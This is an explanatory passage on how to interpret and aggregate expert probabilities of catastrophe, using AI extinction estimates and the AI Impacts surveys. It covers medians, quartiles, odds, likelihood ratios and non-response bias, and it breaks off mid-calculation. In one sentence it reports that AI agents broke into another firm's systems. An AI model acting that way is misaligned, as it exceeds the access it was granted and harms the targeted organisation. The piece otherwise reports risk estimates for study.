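# How to interpret and combine expert probabilities of catastrophe

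## What experts state when they put a probability on a catastrophe

An expert probability of catastrophe is a specialist's estimate, given as a percentage, of the chance of a disaster such as human extinction, a nuclear war or a great earthquake under a city. Engineers and governments use these estimates when records of past disasters are thin or missing. The best-known current examples concern artificial intelligence, where insiders speak of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Statisticians study how to interpret a single estimate and how to combine several that disagree, and both tasks depend on what the experts meant by their numbers.

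In September 2026 people began arguing about this publicly. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), backed him. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The BBC's *Newsnight* then put the figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate", thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1 percent, and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Jensen Huang,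 chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, countered that the chance by 2030 was zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. In the *Financial Times* the columnist Tim Harford asked what a sensible estimate would look like.

### Degree of belief and long-run frequency

The frequency interpretation, one answer defended by John Venn, Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises, treats a probability as a proportion. SIUE's *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* explains that, on this view, single events are unpredictable, but in the long run a predictable share of some set of cases, called the reference class, turns out a certain way. For example, roughly 400 of a million radium atoms decay in a year, which anyone can check with a counter.

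Forecasters can't calculate the probability of human extinction by counting past cases, because it can happen only once and no one has a list of other civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves. A forecaster could use a substitute class, such as past technologies that alarmed their inventors or species that met a cleverer competitor. These two classes would give very different proportions, and choosing between them requires judgement. A seismologist with a long record of ruptures on a fault has far more evidence, but even she has to judge that the next century will resemble the record.

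The other answer treats a probability as a degree of belief, meaning one person's confidence in a claim. The statistician David Spiegelhalter demonstrates this with a coin in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, an essay first published in December 2024. He flips the coin, peeks at it, covers it up and asks for the probability of heads. Most people hesitate and then say "50–50". The coin has already landed, so their answer reflects only their ignorance of the result. He therefore asks for "your" probability rather than "the" probability. Outside quantum physics, he would use "the" only for a few well-behaved repeatable processes: dice, roulette wheels, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes. He argues that any other probability expresses somebody's uncertainty, and that there is no true value to estimate.

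Spiegelhalter took the idea from Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary whose treatise on probability begins by declaring that probability does not exist. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, argues that de Finetti denied only that probability is an objective property of the world. Costa complains that readers keep taking the statement as a denial of probability altogether, and that Spiegelhalter's advice to act "as if" probability existed revives the confusion. On either reading, Hubinger's 10 percent describes his own confidence rather than a measurement of AI.

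Huang objected to Hinton's estimate by saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). He is right that no experiment produced the figure, and Hinton himself calls all such estimates wild guesses and gut feelings in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But the objection applies equally to Huang's own estimate of zero. Degrees of belief are still open to criticism, because a person's beliefs can contradict one another or be badly calibrated. She is badly calibrated if the things she calls 10 percent likely happen much more or much less often than one time in ten. Nobody can check this for extinction itself, but one can check it for her other forecasts, if she has made any that are precise enough.

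### What 10 percent commits a person to

De Finetti and the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey independently tied degrees of belief to bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. In the betting analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes it, a person's probability for the event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, divided by the $100 prize. Someone who believes the event is 10 percent likely prices the ticket at $10, so she should be glad to buy it at $8 or sell it at $12.

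An urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones allows the same comparison. An interviewer offers an expert a choice between $100 if the event happens and $100 if a ball drawn blind is red. If she really believes the event has a 10 percent probability, she will not care which bet she gets. If she prefers to bet on the event, the interviewer replaces white balls with red ones until she no longer does. The number of red balls is then her probability in percent.

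A bet on extinction is a poor way to measure an expert's probability, since nobody would be left to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man in Britain who, at the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The bookmaker could have offered any odds, because he would never have had to pay. The usual solution is to drop the transaction and ask the expert what price she would call fair if she did not yet know which side of the bet she would have to take. The urn method is simpler still, because it requires no mention of money. She is asked only which she thinks is more likely, the catastrophe or drawing a red ball.

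Bets also show why a person's probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 percent to extinction, 5 percent to humanity surviving but permanently losing control of its future, and 12 percent to "one or the other". An opponent sells her a ticket on each of the two separate outcomes, for $10 and $5, and buys from her a ticket on "one or the other" for $12. Each ticket pays $100 if its outcome happens. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses $3. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person is safe from Dutch books if and only if her numbers obey the laws of probability, which here require 15 percent for the combined event.

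Taken literally, a probability of zero is a much stronger commitment than one of 10 percent. Huang would have to be willing to give away tickets that pay out if the world ends. He also could never learn that he was wrong, because the standard rule for updating divides the probability of the event and the evidence together by the probability of the evidence. If the event starts at zero, the numerator stays at zero whatever the evidence. Presumably he meant "too small to bother with", which could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

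The bet does not show how firmly a person holds her number. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Suppose one urn holds 10 red balls and 90 white, and a second holds 100 balls of a single color, with a 10 percent chance that they are red. A ticket that pays $100 if the first ball drawn is red is worth $10 for either urn. If that ball is red and is mixed back in, the same ticket on the next draw is still worth $10 for the first urn but $100 for the second. An expert whose 10 percent resembles the second urn expects to change her mind a great deal as evidence arrives, for example about whether today's safety methods still work on more capable systems.

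### The four parts of a forecast

A complete forecast names an event, a time horizon (the period within which the event must happen), the conditions under which the forecast holds, and the information the forecaster had. Public statements usually leave out at least one of these. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* listed estimates from Hinton, Hubinger, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. These estimates concern several claims, although the article described them as "different numbers on the same claim". Hinton alone has given a probability of 10 to 20 percent both to AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*) and to "catastrophic harm" (NDTV Profit, *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*).

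| Forecaster | Probability | Event | Horizon | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none | Axios |
| Hinton, to the BBC | about 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none | NDTV |
| Hinton, elsewhere | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "coming decades" | none | Constantin |
| Hinton, to NDTV | 10–20% | catastrophic harm | none | none | NDTV Profit |
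| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none | Axios |
| Huang | 0% | the world ends | by 2030 | none | Tom's Hardware |
| Yudkowsky, with Nate Soares | near certainty | everyone dies | none | if labs build superhuman AI with present methods | International Business Times |

The definition of the event causes the most trouble. "Extinction" means that no human is left alive. "Extinction or permanent disempowerment", which is close to the wording in surveys by the research group AI Impacts, also covers a future in which billions of people live on but machines make the decisions. "The death of a tenth of humanity" means about 800 million deaths, after which the species could well recover. It includes extinction but not a loss of control in which nobody dies. A coherent forecaster therefore can't give extinction a higher probability than either of the other two events, and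 may give it a much lower one. Reporters can easily blur these distinctions. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Fortune (2026) cut the quotation after "human extinction", which narrowed the event.

Reporting can also change a forecast's time horizon. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says "this decade", which shortens the forecast by about six years, though the article itself keeps his wording. Huang's date is also 2030, so he and Hubinger don't strictly contradict each other. A person could hold both views by expecting all of the danger after 2030. Comparing such numbers properly requires converting them to a common period, such as a single year.

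Two forecasts can conflict even when they cover different events and different periods. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which AI systems do the forecasting. Their forecasts put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. If AI caused human extinction by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger's forecast implies a chance of more than 10 percent for the 2050 event, at least twice the project's figure.

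Two experts can agree about the technology and still give different overall probabilities of extinction because they disagree about politics. Both might put the chance at 16 percent if governments pass no new regulation and 4 percent if they do. If the first thinks regulation is 10 percent likely, her overall figure is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 4 = 14.8 percent. If the second thinks it is 90 percent likely, the figure is 5.2 percent. Yudkowsky's near certainty is conditional on someone building superhuman AI by present methods, so it is compatible with a modest overall figure if one expects nobody to do so. Hubinger stated no condition. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he did say that existing models pose a low risk and that future systems able to improve themselves worry him. That describes how he expects the danger to arise, and his 10 percent should already allow for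 the chance that such systems do not arrive within the decade.

An expert's degree of belief depends on what that person knew at the time. Hubinger works at a company that sees its own models before the public does, and he wrote weeks after the news that AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Marks reported that more senior employees were more concerned, which may be because senior staff know more or because worried people are more likely to make a career of this work. Hinton's answer to the BBC adds less independent information than it seems to, because the interviewer had given him Hubinger's figure and asked for his opinion of it. His agreement is some evidence that the number is not absurd, but he did not make a separate estimate.

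### Median, mean, quartiles, odds and log-odds

An analyst with many forecasts needs ways to summarise them. The examples here use two invented panels of five experts. The experts on the divided panel answer 0.5, 1, 10, 25 and 60 percent, while all five on the agreed panel answer 10 percent.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. It is 10 percent for both panels. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. It is 10 percent for the agreed panel but 96.5 / 5 = 19.3 percent for the divided one, because the single answer of 60 percent pulls it up. The quartiles are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the ordered answers. With five answers, these are the second and the fourth, so the quartiles are 10 and 10 percent for the agreed panel and 1 and 25 percent for the divided one.

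Odds express a probability as a ratio. They are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 10 percent corresponds to odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9 (about 0.111), and 5 percent corresponds to 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19 (about 0.053). Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, 50 percent becomes 0, 10 percent becomes −2.20, and 5 percent becomes −2.94. The scale is symmetric around 0, so 90 percent becomes +2.20. It has no end in either direction. A probability of 1 percent is −4.60, 0.1 percent is −6.91, and zero has no finite value. Statisticians like log-odds because they can add independent pieces of evidence on this scale, which they can't do with percentages.

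### How researchers gather the numbers

Hubinger's figure came from a social media post and Hinton's from a television interview. Researchers who want comparable numbers use more systematic methods.

In a mass survey, researchers send the same questionnaire to hundreds or thousands of specialists, who answer alone and usually within minutes. The questions specify the event and sometimes the time horizon, and the large sample shows how much opinion varies within a field. Respondents may have no practice in forecasting, and many of those invited never reply.

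Forecasting tournaments grew out of Tetlock's complaint that pundits make predictions too vague to be proved wrong. According to Harford, Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Organisers then score the forecasts using a rule under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Participants can often read one another's arguments and revise their forecasts. Waiting doesn't work for extinction, because no one would be alive to score the forecasts that came true. Organisers therefore also ask about smaller losses that people can observe, such as a thousand deaths, in the hope that skill at forecasting these carries over to extinction.

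Structured expert elicitation is slower and involves fewer people, often no more than a dozen or two. Analysts of nuclear safety and earthquake hazard have used it for decades. A facilitator first gets the experts to agree on exactly what they are estimating and trains them to express uncertainty as numbers. Each expert then answers privately, explains their reasoning to the others and may revise their answer. In some versions, the facilitator also asks test questions to which only the organisers know the answers, and gives more weight to experts who do well.

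## What a median of 10 percent says and what it leaves out

Journalists usually report a mass survey by its median. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, most recently in December 2024, and published the results of that round in September 2026. The median probability given for human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent. The agreed panel (five answers of 10 percent) and the divided panel (0.5, 1, 10, 25 and 60 percent) both have that median too, so it doesn't show whether the researchers agree.

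### What follows from a median

A median of 10 percent means that at least half of the respondents answered 10 percent or more and at least half answered 10 percent or less. Anyone who answered exactly 10 percent counts in both groups. On the divided panel, three experts fall in each group, and on the agreed panel, all five fall in both.

The median doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from 10. If the expert at 60 percent switched to 100 and the one at 0.5 percent switched to zero, the median would not change. Researchers like the median because a few careless or extreme answers can't distort it. But it also stays the same when experts at either end change their minds for good reasons.

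The most common misreading treats the median as a belief the experts share. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, an article about AI Impacts' 2023 round, attributed to more than 1,500 researchers the view that "there is a 5 percent chance" of superhuman AI causing human extinction, but 5 percent was the median of their answers. If a journalist wrote of the divided panel that "experts believe there is a 10 percent chance", the sentence would be true of only one of the five experts. Two of the others put the risk at 1 percent or less, and two put it at 25 percent or more.

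BroBible also narrowed the event to extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods, but in it Katja Grace, who leads the project, concedes that the answers don't show how much probability respondents placed on literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster.

The median of 10 percent is a probability, so reporting it as "ten percent of experts believe AI will destroy us" mistakes it for a share of experts. The median can't be used to work out how many experts think the catastrophe more likely than not. One in five do on the divided panel and none do on the agreed panel, though both panels have the same median.

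"The typical expert thinks the risk is 10 percent" is more accurate, and it is true of the panel that agrees. On the divided panel, it describes only one expert, and nobody else's answer is within a factor of two of hers. With an even number of experts, it may describe none of them, because the median is by convention the midpoint of the two middle answers. If five experts answer 1 percent and five answer 19 percent, the median is 10 percent, although none of the ten gave that answer.

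The medians of experts' probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other, even when each expert is consistent. Suppose three experts consider two possible causes of a catastrophe, A and B, at most one of which can occur. The first expert gives 10 percent to A and zero to B, the second gives zero to A and 10 percent to B, and the third gives zero to both. The median is zero for each cause but 10 percent for "A or B", because two of the three experts give 10 percent to that combined event. A person who adopted these medians as her own probabilities would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees her a loss.

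Medians are useful for settling claims about majorities. AI Impacts notes that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. A median of 5 or 10 percent refutes this for the researchers who replied, even if their individual guesses are inaccurate.

### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The researchers collected the names of people who had published in any of six venues in 2022, found about 20,000 email addresses and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, from 15 percent of the working addresses.

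To keep the survey short and test the effect of wording, the researchers gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The most general was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was about the probability of the same outcome resulting from a failure to control advanced AI, and the third limited the general question to the next 100 years.

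The general question got 1,321 answers, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculated from the published data that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

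The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu gives the figures for December 2024. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Across all three wordings, which drew 1,489 answers in total, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

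The quartiles for December 2024 were about 1, 10 and 25 percent, according to the essayist Richard Hanania. The invented divided panel has the same quartiles, and its mean of 19.3 percent is also close to the survey's, so it represents the real respondents fairly well.

Researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk, since the upper quartile is 25 times the lower one, but Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything. If the lower quartile is 1 percent, then at least three quarters of the respondents gave 1 percent or more, so a large majority puts the risk above one in a thousand. Portfolio.hu also reports that 72 percent wanted society to put more or much more effort into AI safety research, although respondents split almost evenly over whether AI should advance faster, slower or at its current speed.

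A large sample can make this disagreement look smaller than it is. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the 2023 mean has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so AI Impacts knows the average opinion of researchers like its respondents to within about a point. More respondents would make that estimate more precise even if they disagreed just as much. Grace and her co-authors make the same point about their forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task. The confidence band in their chart is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because more people answered, and individual forecasts had not converged.

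### Round numbers and sudden jumps

The median on the general question doubled between the two rounds, from 5 to 10 percent. Most of the increase comes from how people choose numbers rather than from a large change of opinion.

Respondents could enter any number, but they evidently preferred round ones. Of the eight medians AI Impacts lists for the questions about extinction-level outcomes in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, six are exactly 5 percent and two are exactly 10 percent. If many people had answered 6, 7 or 8 percent, some of the medians would probably have been one of those numbers.

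When few answers lie between 5 and 10 percent, a small number of changed answers can move the median from 5 to 10. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 30 answer 1 percent or less, 23 answer 5 percent and 47 answer 10 percent or more. The median is 5 percent, because 53 of the answers are 5 or below. If four of the researchers who answered 5 change to 10, only 49 answers are 5 or below, and the median doubles to 10 percent while the mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

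The 2023 data show the same effect within a single round. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give the share of respondents at 10 percent or more for each wording:

| Wording in 2023 | Share answering 10% or more | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Any future AI advances | 47% | 5% |
| Failure to control advanced AI | 51% | 10% |
| Any future AI advances, within 100 years | 41% | 5% |

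The first two groups' shares differ by four percentage points, and one group's median is twice the other's. The first and third groups' shares differ by six points, but their medians are the same.

Between 2023 and December 2024, the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more on the general wording rose by at least three percentage points. It was 47 percent in 2023 and must have been at least 50 percent in December 2024 for the median to reach 10. The rise was probably about four points, because the combined share for all wordings went from about 47 percent to 51 percent. The 2023 combined share, which weights the three wordings by the number of people who answered each, matches the share for the general wording alone.

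The mean on the general wording rose by 2.1 points, ten times as much as in the example of the hundred researchers, so some answers further up the scale must have been higher too. Each round surveyed a different year's authors, and different people replied, so the rise doesn't show that individual researchers changed their minds. A fair headline would still have been that the share of researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more rose from just under half to just over half.

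"Just over half" is slightly too strong. With 1,489 answers, random variation in who replied gives a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points either way, so the share of all such researchers who would answer 10 percent or more could be above or below 50 percent. A repeat of the survey in the same month might have produced a median of 5 percent. The rise in the share since 2023 is somewhat larger than random variation usually produces.

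Opinion can also shift a good deal without changing the median. AI Impacts asks all its respondents to suppose that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving at least 10 percent to the worst outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. The median was 5 percent in both years. The ten-point fall in the share didn't change the median because the share was below one half in both years. Anyone who followed only the medians would have concluded that researchers' opinions stayed the same from 2022 to 2023 and that they became twice as worried by the end of 2024.

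### The language models' 10 percent

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put AI Impacts' general question to 241 large language models from 33 developers. He asked each model for a probability, a 90 percent confidence interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He repeated every query five times and averaged the answers.

The models' median answer was 10.0 percent and their mean was 10.2. The median was the same as that of the researchers surveyed in December 2024, but the models' answers varied far less. Their standard deviation was 4.6 points, compared with 23.0 for the researchers surveyed in 2023, and the middle 90 percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. At least half of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave answers outside that range, since a quarter answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent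 or more.

Averaging smooths out each model's own fluctuations, so the models look slightly more uniform than they are. Based on Kauk's figures for how closely repeated answers from the same model agreed, single answers would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, which is still about a quarter of the researchers' spread.

The language models' 241 answers would confirm the human median only if the models had reached them independently. Developers train these models on overlapping collections of text, which include news reports about AI risk and may include AI Impacts' question and the published results. Kauk found a word such as "survey", "researchers" or "experts" in 18 percent of the models' explanations. He considers it unlikely that the models judged independently, and thinks they plausibly repeated an average of what people have written, shaped by the later training that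 developers use to adjust a model's behavior. If so, the 241 answers contain little more information than one careful reading of the same texts.

The models can't all have copied the researchers' latest median. About half of them came out before March 2026, and AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September. But the 2023 paper, with its medians of 5 and 10 percent, had been online since January 2024, and so had many public statements in the same range. The exact match at 10 percent is also partly luck, since it appears only when the models are compared with the December 2024 round. Kauk compared them with the researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median of 5 percent was half the models' figure.

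Two of Kauk's results fit simple copying less well. First, more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical figure rose from 7.0 percent for a model that costs $0.03 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to 13.2 percent for one that costs $16. Second, models that reasoned for longer gave about the same estimate but raised the upper end of their range. Kauk treats both results as associations that could have several causes. Better models' estimates might reflect information about their own abilities, or only a different selection of human opinion that those models have absorbed.

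The study also distinguishes disagreement between respondents from each respondent's uncertainty. The newer models' estimates were closer together than the older models' estimates, but their individual ranges extended higher. The members of a group can all estimate 10 percent while each thinks the right figure might be much higher.

### Who was asked and who replied

The median describes the people who answered, so critics of AI Impacts have concentrated on who they were. A survey at Harvard shows how much this can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a public talk on the subject answered an adapted version of the general question. Before the talk, the median answer fell in the band from 40 to 60 percent, and the mean was 50.5 percent. The first reason the paper gives for the gap with AI Impacts' respondents is that the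 audience had chosen to come. Others include altered wording and two years of progress in AI.

AI Impacts invites every author it can find at its six venues rather than asking for volunteers, but this leaves out people who don't publish there. According to Portfolio.hu, the researchers behind the December 2024 round think they probably underrepresented staff at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these venues. If Samuel Marks of Anthropic is right that more senior people in AI companies are more worried, a full sample of the industry would have a higher median. In the 2023 data, however, Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

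People who publish AI papers may also differ from other well-informed people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. It isn't obvious whether this would raise or lower the median, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may expect great benefits and still fear a catastrophe. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought machines that surpass people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent.

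Critics have also argued that people who fear AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts replies first that in 2023, 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the final page, and few skipped the ordinary questions. Grace works out the worst case, in which everyone who left early or skipped the extinction question was among the least concerned. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is 5 percent, the same as the recorded median.

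No such calculation is possible for the people who never began the survey. They made up about 85 percent of those invited in 2023 and 90 percent in 2024, and if all of them would have answered zero, the true median would be zero. AI Impacts notes that its response rate was normal for a survey of this size, citing an analysis in which the expected rate is about 10 percent when organisers invite more than 20,000 people. But even with a normal response rate, the results can be biased if the people who didn't reply think differently from those who did.

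AI Impacts has better arguments here. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients couldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. The payment gave people without strong opinions a reason to take part. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, which limits how many could have been committed safety researchers. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5 percent, so worried people with a strong interest in the subject can't have produced that figure.

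Other differences were small or had the opposite effect. Women were about a third less likely to reply than the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation lowered the result. AI Impacts knows less about people who refused because they disapproved of such surveys. In 2024 it asked non-respondents why they had not replied. Only twelve answered, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research.

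These replies strongly support the claim AI Impacts set out to defend, that the median for 2023 was at least 5 percent. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 58 percent of 2,704 respondents gave 5 percent or more. Removing 400 of those who did would still leave the share above half.

The median of 10 percent is much more sensitive to response bias. In December 2024, across the three wordings, respondents who gave 10 percent or more outnumbered the others by about 30 out of 1,489. If 30 worried researchers had replied only because the subject interested them, an unbiased survey would have found that half or slightly fewer gave 10 percent or more. None of AI Impacts' arguments rules out a bias of 2 percent. With such a bias, it would still be true that about half of these researchers give 10 percent or more, but the median might not have doubled.

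Portfolio.hu mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 10 percent and still worry most about disinformation, which she thinks is already happening. In AI Impacts' own data for December 2024, 83 percent of respondents considered false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

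### What to report beside the median

The simplest addition to the median is the two outer quartiles. The December 2024 result then becomes "a quarter answered 1 percent or less, half answered 10 percent or more, and a quarter answered 25 percent or more", which shows in one sentence that the respondents disagreed. In the panel that agreed, all three quartiles are 10 percent, so reporting them distinguishes the two panels.

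| Group | Median | Mean | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed panel | 10% | 10% | quartiles 10% and 10% | invented |
| Divided panel | 10% | 19.3% | quartiles 1% and 25% | invented |
| Researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | middle 90% from 0% to 70% | Grace and colleagues; Kauk |
| Researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | quartiles about 1% and 25% | Portfolio.hu; Hanania |
| Language models, 2026 | 10.0% | 10.2% | middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% | Kauk |

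The mean is worth reporting too, because a mean well above the median is a sign that some respondents gave very high answers. It can't replace the quartiles, since changing one expert's answer from zero to 60 percent raises the mean as much as changing six experts' answers from zero to 10 percent.

Quartiles can still hide how opinions are distributed. Quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent could come from three camps, each clustered at one of those numbers, or from answers spread evenly between them. A histogram, which uses bars to show how many people gave answers in each range, distinguishes these cases and also reveals the preference for round numbers. But if the bars are ten points wide, an answer of 0.01 percent falls in the same bar as one of 5 percent, which is 500 times as large. A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the probability by the same amount, separates these answers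 but cannot show zero. Kauk handles this by drawing every answer of 0.1 percent or less at the bottom of the axis.

The share of respondents at or above a fixed threshold is the best figure for following opinion over time. If four respondents in a hundred change their answer from 5 to 10 percent, the share at 10 percent or more rises by exactly four points. Survey organisers should choose the thresholds before they see the data, so that they can't pick the ones that make the result most alarming or most reassuring. Using several thresholds, such as 1, 10, 25 and 50 percent, is better than using one.

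They also need to state whether the threshold itself counts, because so many people answer exactly 10 percent that "10 or more" and "more than 10" can describe very different shares. The 2023 paper uses both phrases for the same figures, but only "10 or more" fits the medians. For the wording about failure to control AI, the share was 51 percent. If 51 percent had answered more than 10, the median would have been above 10, but it was 10.

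## How large the gap between 5 percent and 10 percent is

Suppose two forecasters agree on the event, the time horizon and the conditions, but one gives a probability of 5 percent and the other 10 percent. How far apart they are depends on the measure. The difference in expected deaths is large, and it would take a moderate amount of evidence to move from one estimate to the other. But we could learn almost nothing from a single outcome about which forecast was better.

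### Points, losses and odds

The gap is 5 percentage points. One forecaster gives a 95 percent chance that the catastrophe won't happen and the other gives 90 percent, so both think it probably won't.

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives, and a 10 percent chance means 800 million. By this measure, the problem is twice as big at 10 percent as at 5 percent.

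Presentation affects how large either number seems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when they read it as a percentage than as a frequency, such as 1 in 20. It also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. The gap is therefore better presented as "5 in 100 versus 10 in 100" than as "1 in 20 versus 1 in 10", where the larger risk has the smaller denominator.

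The odds are 1 to 19 for the first forecaster and 1 to 9 for the second, so they differ by a factor of 19/9, or 2.1. This factor measures how much evidence lies between them, because a person who learns something new should multiply her old odds by its likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't):

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

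Suppose a warning sign appears in 42 percent of cases that end in catastrophe and in 20 percent of those that don't. Its likelihood ratio is 2.1, so a forecaster at 5 percent who sees it should move to 10 percent. If two forecasters are at 5 and 10 percent, one such observation, known to only one of them, would account for their whole disagreement. In information theory, evidence that doubles the odds is one bit, and the gap between 5 and 10 percent is 1.08 bits.

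The evidence needed to raise a probability by five percentage points depends on the starting probability. Moving from 50 to 55 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, while moving from 0.1 to 5.1 percent requires one of about 54.

### How many events would separate the two forecasters

If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 5 percent gave that outcome a probability of 95 percent, and the one who said 10 percent gave it 90. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, in favor of the first forecaster. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would now put 51 percent on the first. If the catastrophe does happen, the ratio is 0.10/0.05, or 2, in favor of the second, though there may be no survivors to make the comparison.

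Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* makes this point about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. If humanity survives to 2100, that will be little evidence of whether the people who gave AI extinction 3 percent or those who gave it 0.4 percent were right, because survival is only about 1.03 times as likely (0.996/0.97) under the lower figure.

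Many comparable events would provide more evidence about which forecaster is closer. Two seismologists might study many similar faults, far enough apart to rupture independently. For every fault, one gives a 5 percent chance of a large earthquake within a decade and the other gives 10 percent. Each fault that has a large quake in that time doubles the odds in favor of the second seismologist, while each fault that stays quiet multiplies the odds in favor of the first by about 1.06, so it takes about 13 quiet faults to cancel one quake.

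Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions, so the average evidence from one fault is easy to calculate. If 10 percent is the right figure, the expected log-likelihood ratio in favor of the second seismologist is

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) = 0.06931 − 0.04866 = 0.02065

Evidence of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of ln 20 = 2.996. Dividing this by 0.02065 gives about 145 faults. If 5 percent is right, the expected log-likelihood ratio in favor of the first seismologist is

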